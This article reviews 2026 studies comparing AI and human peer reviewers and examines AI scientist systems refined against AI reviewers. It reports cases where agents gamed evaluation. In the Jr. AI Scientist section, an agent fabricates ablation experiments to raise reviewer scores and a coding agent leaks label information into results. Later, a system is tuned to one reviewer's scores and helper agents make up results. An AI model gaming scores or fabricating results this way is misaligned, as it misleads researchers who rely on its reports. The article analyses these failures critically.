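Tests with planted errors show whether a reviewer finds known faults, but most criticisms in a real review concern faults that nobody planted, so an expert has to judge whether each one is correct and important. Scientists did this for reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They found that AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but that the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more important. Other comparisons from 2026 mostly favour AI reviews more strongly, but they rely more on overall impressions of a review, sometimes another LLM's.

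### Why researchers began to grade single criticisms

Most earlier tests compared an AI reviewer's score or verdict with the human one, which is an unreliable standard because human committees often disagree. Kim and colleagues add that comparing verdicts hides what authors most need to know. An AI reviewer that exaggerates trivial faults can match as many human decisions as one that misses a serious flaw in the method.

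Grading criticisms also makes it easier to test AI reviewers outside machine learning, where few journals publish their reviews of rejected papers. All 82 papers in this study eventually appeared in a journal, so a test of verdicts would have included no rejections.

### The study of 82 papers

Kim and colleagues chose papers whose reviews were public and whose authors had posted the submitted version online, so the AI reviewers could read the same draft as the human ones. Of these papers, 38 were in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences.

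The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the manuscript, figures, supplementary files and any submitted code, which 74% of papers had. Each could also run commands and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. Each gave at most five criticisms per paper and supported them with quotations. The human reviews, up to three per paper, contained 8.8 criticisms on average.

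The 45 scientists graded 2,960 human and AI criticisms, then picked the best and worst human reviews of each paper as reference points. In the table, a criticism passes all three tests if it is correct, has the highest level of significance and comes with enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct points (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passes all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
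| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

In the last column, GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is statistically significant (p = 0.009). The other two models did about as well as the top-rated human, and all three clearly beat the lowest-rated human. But the AI reviewers were wrong or unclear in 14% to 18% of their criticisms, compared with 8% for the top-rated human.

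The limit of five criticisms probably helped the AI reviewers, because a reviewer who makes only a few points can leave out the weak ones. Kim and colleagues instead call the limit a stricter bar for AI. The top-rated humans made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests, or about 5.0 per paper, and GPT-5.2 made 259, or about 2.4 per paper. Both counts include a second round of grading for 27 papers. The top-rated humans also made about 5.5 weaker criticisms per paper, compared with 1.7 for GPT-5.2, so which review is more useful depends on how much the author minds sorting through the weaker ones.

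The scientists' judgements of whole reviews also look less favourable to AI than the last column. They considered GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, Claude's in 32.1% and Gemini's in 30.3%.

The grades behind these percentages are uncertain. Two scientists separately graded 908 of the criticisms. Both called 743 of them correct and about 36 incorrect, and they disagreed about the other 129. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the same scientist graded all the reviews of a given paper, but experts would differ on many of the AI reviewers' "errors".

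The AI criticisms also had a distinctive format with quotations, so the scientists could probably tell which criticisms came from AI. Because the papers appeared between 2020 and October 2025, the models' training data may have included some of the published versions, or even the reviews.

### Can an LLM do the grading?

To avoid repeating the scientists' 469 hours of work for every new model, Kim and colleagues built an automated version of the test, PeerReview Bench, in which an LLM grades the criticisms. They first checked three LLM graders against the scientists' grades. The LLMs agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other.

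But the automated test passed a larger share of criticisms than the scientists had. On 78 papers, it passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists had passed 60% in the original study. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 75% and 53%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro they were 53% and 50%. A grader can agree with experts on most criticisms and still pass far too many, if most of its mistakes are to pass criticisms that experts would reject. The gap also varies by model, so the test may not rank newer models as experts would.

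The automated test suggests that the limit of five criticisms kept the AI reviewers from raising more of the good human ones. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 fifteen criticisms per paper, it raised 42% of the good human criticisms, up from 27%, and about 95% of its own criticisms still passed.

### Recurring weaknesses and strengths

The scientists also wrote comments on the AI reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of these comments into 16 kinds of weakness. The five most common account for almost three-quarters of them:

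- The reviewer did not know what is normal in the field (54 comments).
- It was too harsh or demanded work beyond the scope of the paper (46).
- It said something was missing that was in the paper (37).
- It repeated what the other AI reviewers had said (28).
- It was vague or wordy and did not say what to change (24).

The first weakness is mostly misjudging how much something matters. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The criticism was accurate, but the expert pointed out that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such information internally and nobody expects them to release it with a paper.

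A plainer error is to claim that a paper lacks something it contains. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution in China for not correcting for a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation and several lines explaining that correction. According to Kim and colleagues, such errors happen because the system summarises the manuscript, code and search results when they exceed what the model can process at once, and loses details.

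Another 132 comments described strengths. The most common was attention to statistics and methods (45 comments), followed by reading the submitted code (28). For a paper on using neural networks to model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the algorithm and the code, and found that readers could not tell which version the researchers had used. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

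Kim and colleagues say that humans do not share the 16 weaknesses. This claim is too strong, because they did not sort the faults of the human reviews the same way, and human reviewers also make excessive demands and overlook things.

### Do AI reviewers all say the same thing?

Kim and colleagues paired each criticism with every criticism of the same paper by another reviewer, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the two made the same point about the same part of the paper. They did in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers but only 3.1% of pairs from two humans. (A later section of the paper gives 20.9% and 3.4%.)

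This nearly sevenfold difference is partly due to the AI reviews being shorter, with 4.2 criticisms on average compared with 8.8 in the human ones. Two identical reviews with four criticisms each would match on 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%, while two identical reviews with nine each would match on 9 of 81, or 11%. Multiplying the overlap by the average number of criticisms gives about 0.9 matches in another AI review for each AI criticism, and about 0.3 in another human review for each human one. The AI reviewers therefore repeated each other roughly three times as much as the humans did, which means a second AI reviewer adds much less than a second human.

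An AI reviewer is more useful alongside human ones. It raised 27% of a given human reviewer's points, about the same as another human did (26%), although it made only half as many criticisms. No human raised about a quarter of the AI's criticisms, and 82% of those were correct.

Three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the criticisms that human reviewers made, though they commented on the relevant part of the paper for 83% of them. An author who received three AI reviews instead of three human ones would therefore miss more than half of the specific objections.

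*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns raised by human reviewers than a single human reviewer did, but that most of this advantage disappeared after controlling for review length.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI's pilot tested AI reviews in a working conference. As Biswas and colleagues describe it, the system produced reviews for all 22,977 papers in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 each. It worked as follows:

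1. Software converts the PDF into text that preserves equations and tables. GPT-5 receives both versions, because it often misread equations and tables in the PDF alone.
2. GPT-5 examines the paper in five stages: its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run its own Python scripts to check the evaluations and correctness, and search for related published work to judge significance.
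3. GPT-5 combines its findings into a draft review, checks the draft against the paper and revises it.
4. A smaller model, o4-mini, looks for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identity, and the organisers inspect the reviews it flags.

Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found no invented references. The only error they found was a real paper cited with the wrong venue.

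In an optional survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated how far they agreed with statements about a review, on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Human reviews did better on the other three, as respondents thought AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

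The overall leads for AI reviews may be exaggerated because the mix of authors and committee members rating each kind of review was different. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review one point lower than committee members did, this alone would put AI reviews 0.37 points ahead. Comparing the ratings within each group avoids this problem, and the differences were smaller among committee members than among authors.

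Authors also had a reason to resent the human reviews, whose scores could get a paper rejected. The AI reviews had no scores, and everyone knew which reviews were AI-generated.

About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

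Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The full five-stage system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The final reviews left out some errors that the stages had caught. The significance stage caught 53% of the errors of its own type, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%. The detection rates are hard to interpret because many of the planted errors were trivial. Two people checked a sample of 35, and both considered only 22 serious enough for a reviewer to raise.

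### AI against paid experts

King and Worthington, of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, make the strongest claim for AI reviews. They concluded in October 2026 that AI reviews are now better than expert human ones by every measure they could construct.

King and Worthington used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a service run by their institute that pays outside experts to review researchers' drafts before journal submission. The manuscripts had received 134 human reviews between 2019 and 2026. The reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality.

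Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each manuscript in two ways. In the "matched" condition, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, which King and Worthington chose because it comes from a different company than Claude. It compared whole reviews and rated them in up to seven areas. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) lists these as theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

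GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, its choice changed when the order of the reviews changed. The result was almost the same when GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript.

Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs of reviews and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors did not know an AI had written one review in each pair. With so few judgements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, but even 70% would be a clear preference.

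King and Worthington found that AI reviews still won when they compared only reviews of similar length, and when an AI had rewritten the human reviews in its own style. Many of the manuscripts were several years old, so Claude may have known about later research that the human reviewers could not have read. This cannot explain the overall result, because Claude's reviews won for nearly all the manuscripts, including recent ones.

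Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, praises the study's many checks but thinks such a high success rate should raise suspicion. A win rate measures how consistently a judge prefers one side, not how much better that side is. If GPT-5.5 favors a feature that all of Claude's reviews share, such as thoroughness, it could choose them every time even when the difference in quality is small. Erz also reports other researchers' objections that few of the papers were qualitative, that an LLM generated the areas for comparison, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects.

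The editors had an even more basic limitation because, according to EconoTimes, they had not read the manuscripts. They could judge whether a review was clear, thorough and constructive, but often could not tell whether it was right.

### Which reviewer makes more mistakes?

A separate check of accuracy found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims in the matched AI reviews (5.5%) and 152 of 956 in the human reviews (15.9%). This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers made more errors than the best human reviewer.

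Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models in the *Nature* study and may well be more accurate. But the two studies also define errors differently. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. This catches a reviewer who says a correction is missing when it is on the next page, but it misses the weakness the scientists mentioned most often. For example, it would not catch GPT-5.2's complaint about the particle physics paper, because nothing in that manuscript explains what physicists normally publish.

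King and Worthington did not test whether authors who followed the AI's advice ended up with better papers, or whether the reviews would help an editor decide what to publish. Reviewers were told to be comprehensive and helpful and not to focus on whether the paper suited a particular journal. LLMs are good at being comprehensive, while a busy human may think two pages of advice are enough. Turner reads the study as evidence that AI can help authors improve a paper, but would leave the choice of what to publish to an accountable person.

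### Why the comparisons disagree

King and Worthington cite two smaller studies with opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) had two editors at a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which ones AI had written. The editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

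Both studies were in medicine, so a broad difference between fields is unlikely to explain the conflict. A more likely reason is that they measured different things. An editor can rate a review highly for being clear and well organised even if it raises fewer distinct points than a human specialist would.

The results seem to depend heavily on who judges the reviews. The scientists in the *Nature* study, who graded every criticism of a paper in their own field, rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one about half the time. The editors who had not read the manuscripts preferred the AI review 87% of the time, and GPT-5.5 preferred it almost always. The newer model could account for some of this difference, but the generous grades in PeerReview Bench are a good reason not to rely on one LLM to judge another's review.

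The design of the AI reviewer matters too. The AAAI system found 50% more planted errors than a single prompt did, and Kim and colleagues' reviewers could read code that a chatbot given only the manuscript would not see. The studies used different models, prompts, fields, judges and measures, so it is impossible to say how much each choice contributed. Researchers could find out by having specialists and non-specialists grade the same reviews from old and new models.

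### Would the results hold for AI-written papers?

None of these comparisons was designed to test reviews of AI-written papers. The *Nature* papers are especially unrepresentative because selective journals went on to publish them all, so most of the useful criticisms were probably about improving sound work. A paper by an AI scientist system may report an experiment that never took place, or describe a method that its code does not implement.

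The low error rate that King and Worthington found could be misleading for such papers, because their check assumes the manuscript is true. Suppose a manuscript reports results from an experiment that the AI system never ran. If a reviewer suspects this and says so, the check would count the claim as an error.

Reading the code is the AI reviewers' strength most likely to carry over to AI-written papers. It was useful even for papers whose human authors presumably knew what their software did, and it should be more useful when possibly nobody has checked the code.

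Some of the AI reviewers' weaknesses may also matter less when the papers are by AI systems. The demand for full documentation was unreasonable for a paper from CERN, where a large collaboration keeps and uses the material internally, but it would be reasonable for a paper by an AI system. Poor judgement of novelty would probably matter more, because an AI scientist system can produce many competent papers that add little.

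Agents4Science offers a way to test this. It has 79 papers with both human and AI reviews, almost as many as the 82 in the *Nature* study, and all the reviews are public. Specialists with access to the code could grade each criticism in the same way and see which reviewers found the real problems.

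## What happens when AI-written papers are improved or ranked by AI reviewers?

Developers of AI scientist systems already use AI reviewers on AI-written papers. The system writes a paper, the reviewer scores and criticises it, and the system then revises the paper or keeps the highest-scored of several drafts. Developers also compare average scores to show that one system is better than another. A score that is fairly informative about ordinary papers can become much less informative once a system selects or revises papers to raise it.

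### Choosing the highest-scored draft

Selection inflates scores even when nobody is trying to fool the reviewer. Suppose a system writes several drafts whose true quality averages 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The reviewer's score for each draft is its true quality plus an error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.8. Scores then have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, which would be very good for an AI reviewer. The system keeps the draft with the highest score. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the averages are:

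| Drafts written | Score of the chosen draft | True quality of the chosen draft | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The chosen draft is better than a random one, but only 36% (the square of the correlation) of the gain in score reflects better quality, no matter how many drafts the system writes.

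*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this kind of inflation in a simpler setting, where LLMs rewrote their own instructions and versions were kept or dropped based on their scores on a small set of questions. On a separate set of 600 questions, most rewrites after the first hurt performance, and the inflation was about as large as statistical theory predicted.

Rescoring the chosen draft with the same reviewer would remove only the score inflation caused by random variation between runs, so a proper check needs a different reviewer.

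*ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an AI scientist system from Google, shows how much selection can raise a reported acceptance rate. The system wrote three papers on each of five tasks, and an AI reviewer accepted 6 of the 15 (40%). Of the five papers that scored best on their tasks, it accepted four (80%). We would expect about the same result if each paper were accepted at random with a 40% chance, because the chance that at least one of three papers is accepted would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

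### What happened with Jr. AI Scientist

Revision can do more damage than selection, because a system can add false claims that the reviewer rates highly. Atsuyuki Miyai and colleagues at the University of Tokyo saw this while building Jr. AI Scientist and described it in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*.

Their system imitates a student's first research project. It receives a published paper with its code, looks for a limitation and proposes an improvement. A coding agent then implements the idea and keeps changing the code until the results beat the original method. After some ablation studies, a writing agent drafts a paper and revises it in three rounds, partly in response to The AI Scientist's GPT-4o reviewers.

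Miyai and colleagues started from three papers. Two of them, LoCoOp and GL-MCM, were their own and dealt with recognising images that belong to none of the categories a model is given. The third, Min-K%++, was about detecting whether a text was in an LLM's training data. The system wrote six papers from each, 18 in all. Someone who knew the original paper well then read the drafts, checked the results and code, and picked the best of each six.

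DeepReviewer, the model trained on past human reviews, gave the three selected papers 6, 5 and 6.25, an average of 5.75. The average for all 18 was 5.30, while public papers from five other AI scientist systems averaged between 2.75 and 4.50. DeepReviewer was not used in the revisions, so its scores are better evidence than those from the reviewers that guided the writing.

But DeepReviewer would not have picked the same papers as the human expert. Two of the other LoCoOp drafts scored 6.25 and 6.50, above the selected paper's 6, but contained more false numbers and claims, so choosing by score would have produced a less truthful paper. Two drafts are too few to show that false claims usually raise scores, but a high score clearly does not rule them out.

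The revision rounds caused some of the false claims. When an AI reviewer rated the ablation studies as insufficient, the writing agent often fabricated more of them, and the score went up. The agent was working from existing results, so it could not supply real new experiments. The reviewer had only the manuscript and could not distinguish real ablations from fabricated ones. Miyai and colleagues describe this as a recurring problem during development, but they did not measure how often it happened or how much the score rose.

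Miyai and colleagues explicitly told the agent not to invent data or results, even if a reviewer asked for something it did not have, but this did not work well on its own. It helped more to give the agent a structured summary of every experiment, with the settings and the outcome, so that it had enough true material to write about. Automatically converting the ablation results into tables also reduced copying errors. The final papers still contained invented experiments, and the researchers concluded that a person has to check them.

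The coding agent also produced better results that did not reflect real improvements. In the GL-MCM experiments, it often normalised the model's outputs within each batch of images. Each batch contained only familiar or only unfamiliar images, so the normalisation used information about which images were familiar, which the method was supposed to detect itself. An expert would spot this immediately in the code, but a reviewer reading the paper might see only a better result.

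Miyai and colleagues submitted earlier versions of three papers to Agents4Science, which rejected them all. Its AI reviewers generally found the work technically sound and clearly presented, with comprehensive ablation studies. They objected mainly to the small improvements, modest novelty, lack of comparisons with other methods and weak theory. Miyai and colleagues agreed with these objections, but none was about whether the experiments had taken place.

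The developers' own check of the newer papers against the code and results found different problems. The papers cited irrelevant work, claimed that figures showed things they did not, and in one case described a step that the code never used. At least two of the three papers reported supporting experiments that the system had never run. These were in the ablations and analysis, where a false result is harder to notice than in the main table. The check found no invented references and no methods that used the test data improperly.

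Because the reviewers and the developers looked at different versions, we can't conclude that the ablations the reviewers praised were invented. But the comparison shows that a paper can deserve rejection for the reasons an AI reviewer gives and also have a worse problem that the reviewer can't find.

### Does revision help if the system can run experiments?

A system that can run experiments can honestly answer a reviewer's request for a new one. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, tested such a system on 30 ICLR submissions, of which the conference had rejected 25 and narrowly accepted five. In each of five rounds, an agent edited the code, ran experiments and rewrote the manuscript. The original ICLR reviews guided the first round, and an AI reviewer guided the rest. A separate AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, scored every version, but the agent never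 saw its reviews.

The guiding reviewer gave the original papers an average score of 5.37 and each paper's best revision 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. With the Stanford reviewer, which did not guide the revisions, the average rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65 points, or a little over half as much.

Even the 0.65 is probably too high, because it compares one score for the original with the highest of several scores for the revisions. If the Stanford reviewer's scores varied randomly between versions with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of five would be about 0.6 points above average even with no real improvement. But its scores tended to rise from round to round, which random variation would not explain, so some of the improvement is probably real.

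The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in the experiments or writing, but only 2 of 18 in the idea itself. Vats and colleagues checked the novelty objections that remained in the final reviews and found that all 23 papers the reviewer had cited were real and relevant. *HLER* (2026) found a similar pattern with a system that writes economics papers. The average score from the system's internal reviewer rose from 4.8 to 6.3 over the revisions, with a gain of 2.1 points for clarity but only 0.3 for novelty.

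Vats and colleagues also had the agent revise papers using a fixed prompt instead of reviews, and the papers' scores rose much less. They took this as evidence that the reviewer's feedback improved the papers. But only the reviewer that gave the feedback scored both sets of papers, so part of the difference may be that the agent learned what raised this reviewer's scores. Scoring the fixed-prompt papers with the Stanford reviewer as well would have shown whether this was the case.

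Cosmetic changes can also raise a score. Baumann and colleagues found that a single LLM rewrite raised a paper's AI review score more often than it lowered it, for all three reviewer models they tried. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports a larger test in which one LLM reviewed and edited each of 984 language-processing papers ten times. The researchers also re-scored the unedited papers, a control most studies of this kind lack.

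| Edits allowed | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Superficial edits had a real but small effect. After the edits, 36% of scores rose, compared with 27% when nothing was edited, so a developer who reported only the 36% would greatly overstate the effect.

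Surprisingly, allowing the model to invent evidence did not raise scores more. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training kept the model from inventing much, or that its additions contradicted the rest of the paper. Fabrication therefore did not reliably raise scores, at least with this model, although it worked for Jr. AI Scientist. Hatzel and colleagues warn that the problem could still grow, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

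### Progress claims based on AI scores

Lu and colleagues used The AI Scientist's reviewer to argue that the system improves as LLMs do. In *Nature*, they plotted the average review score of the system's papers against the release date of the model that wrote them, from GPT-4 to models released in 2025. Papers by newer models tended to score higher. Each point averages only three or six papers, but the trend is statistically significant, and release date accounts for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). In another test with 30 papers per point, scores also rose when the system could run more experiments. They inferred that future versions would be much more capable.

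The reviewer's leniency would not affect the trend if it were the same for every paper, but errors that grow as the writing models improve would. Newer models write more polished text, and a reviewer that reads only the text might reward the polish even if the experiments are no better. *LLM-REVal* gives some reason for concern, since its LLM reviewers favoured LLM-written papers, with an average score of 6.21 against 5.94.

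The papers quite likely still got better, because newer models are also much better at programming. But we can't tell from the curve how much of the rise in score came from better research. The AI Scientist saves its code and logs, so experts could count the false claims in papers from old and new models and check whether the number fell as scores rose.

*FARS* (2026) uses an AI reviewer to rank systems that write papers. The reviewer gave the 165 papers by the FARS system an average score of 5.00, and 110 papers by other systems an average of 2.74. Human experts reviewed only the FARS papers, so the claim that FARS is better than the other systems depends entirely on the AI reviewer. Fewer than 2% of the FARS papers reached the AI reviewer's acceptance threshold of 6.

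The most ambitious claim comes from *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which reports that papers by Google's system of the same name get higher average ratings from AI reviewers than human-written ones. The system starts from a paper accepted by a leading conference and tries to improve on its method. After drafting a new paper, it gets a review from ScholarPeer, an AI reviewer that two of the same researchers helped build. If the score is below 8, the system runs experiments to answer the criticisms, revises the paper and asks for another review, so the final score is one it has been working to reach.

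Nam and colleagues also used the Stanford reviewer, which they had not used to develop the system. The table gives their results for problems from papers that ICML 2026 chose as spotlights.

| Papers | ScholarPeer score | ScholarPeer accepts | Stanford score | Stanford accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 human-written originals | 6.9 | 80% | 6.1 | 97% |
| 49 by ScientistTwo, before any review | 5.2 | 47% | 5.6 | 49% |
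| The same, after one round | 6.9 | 80% | 5.8 | 73% |
| The same, after two rounds | 7.6 | 94% | 5.7 | 69% |

The first round seems to have helped somewhat, since the Stanford reviewer accepted 12 more of the 49 papers. In the second round, ScholarPeer's average score rose by another 0.7 points, but the Stanford reviewer's fell by 0.1 and it accepted two fewer papers. We would expect this if the second round mostly taught the system to get higher scores from ScholarPeer.

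The two reviewers' scores also differ on whether ScientistTwo beat the humans. Across all three conferences, ScholarPeer gave ScientistTwo's 86 papers an average of 7.5 and the 107 human originals about 6.6. The Stanford reviewer gave the AI papers 5.7 and the originals about 5.8, and accepted 72% of the AI papers and 88% of the originals. Nam and colleagues correctly note that the AI papers' 5.7 average is above the Stanford averages for accepted papers from NeurIPS 2025 (5.5) and ICLR 2026 (5.2). But more than half of the AI papers started from ICML spotlights, and the ICLR average covers only five papers. On the NeurIPS problems alone, the scores were nearly equal, at 5.6 for the AI papers and 5.5 for the human papers.

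The 86 papers also leave out the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo failed to improve the original method. If those count as failures, the Stanford reviewer would accept a ScientistTwo paper for 62 of 107 problems, or 58%. That is still a far higher rate than earlier systems achieved. The same reviewer accepted none of the 21 ScientistOne papers that Nam and colleagues tested, and none of four papers that Agents4Science had accepted.

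ScientistTwo has better safeguards against invented results than Jr. AI Scientist. In an audit of 49 papers, Nam and colleagues reproduced every reported score by rerunning the code, and found no invented references and no method sections that differed from the code. Without a step that compares the paper with the code and corrects the text, only 38 of the 49 method sections matched. The system makes these corrections before the audit, so the perfect result partly reflects preparation for that test. An outside audit with different checks would be more persuasive, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no public release of the system and notes that most of the evidence comes from its developers.

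Claims like these would be convincing if developers set aside a reviewer before they began and used it only once, to score every paper the system wrote or a random sample. They should also have evidence that the reviewer can tell sound AI-written papers from ones with invented experiments. Agreement with ICLR's decisions does not establish this. Outside experts who don't know which papers are AI-written should compare some of them with human papers, and someone should check the papers' claims against the code and logs.

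### What human judges made of AI-written papers

Nam and colleagues had nine experienced reviewers assess 33 of ScientistTwo's papers. The reviewers rated the papers' readiness for a top conference at 3.7 on a five-point scale. They judged the AI papers equal to accepted human papers overall, better on the choice of benchmarks and slightly worse on the soundness of the method. These ratings are stronger evidence than either AI reviewer's scores, but the developers ran the study, and it covers only problems on which the system had succeeded.

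Other systems did less well with human reviewers. In *MLReplicate* (2026), an automated reviewer accepted 10 of 37 AI-written papers, and human experts then judged those ten much more critically. Some of that gap comes from selection, since a reviewer is more likely to accept papers it overrates.

In a harder test, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by The AI Scientist to ordinary peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-written, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and Lu and colleagues withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

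This was the first time a fully AI-generated paper had done so well in the workshop's blind review, but the workshop's standard was low. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Lu and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. They had also picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, partly by checking that the code worked and implemented the idea. They point out that without this filtering, the system would still have written the same papers, along with others. That is true, but it doesn't show how many papers the system has to write to get one that passes.

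Selective reporting can also distort the results of human review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by disclosing all three of their submissions.

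Kirgis and colleagues propose an alternative, the *shadow evaluation*. They give an AI agent the main question of a good paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the personas that LLMs adopt and the other on detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model usage, plus computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but the graders gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, objecting to poorly chosen data, confusing writing and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

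One of the AI reviewers helping the agents was a copy of the model that was given only the finished PDF. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance. It was a useful critic because it raised many of the same problems as the human experts. But it mostly gave a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear rejection, and it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better design.

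The Stanford reviewer was the most lenient of the outside tools, and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave these recommendations too much weight and cited them in their final reports. The same tool was the held-out judge for ScientistTwo, and its independence from that system does not rule out overly generous scores for AI-written papers.

These agents did not invent results to please a reviewer, as Jr. AI Scientist did. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent had made up or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught all of them before the final draft. The agents could run their own experiments, were told to double-check their helpers, and used a newer model, so it is hard to say which of these explains the difference.

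Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have influenced the design. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failures, but both models are now out of date.

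ScientistTwo also used Claude Opus 4.8, along with Gemini 3.6 Flash, but its human reviewers were far more positive, most likely because its task was easier to define. It had a published method to beat, with data and a way to measure success, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as a good answer. ScientistTwo's more elaborate design may have helped too. Researchers could test how far its high ratings carry over to open-ended research by giving it a shadow-evaluation question and comparing the AI reviewers' scores with the original authors' grades.
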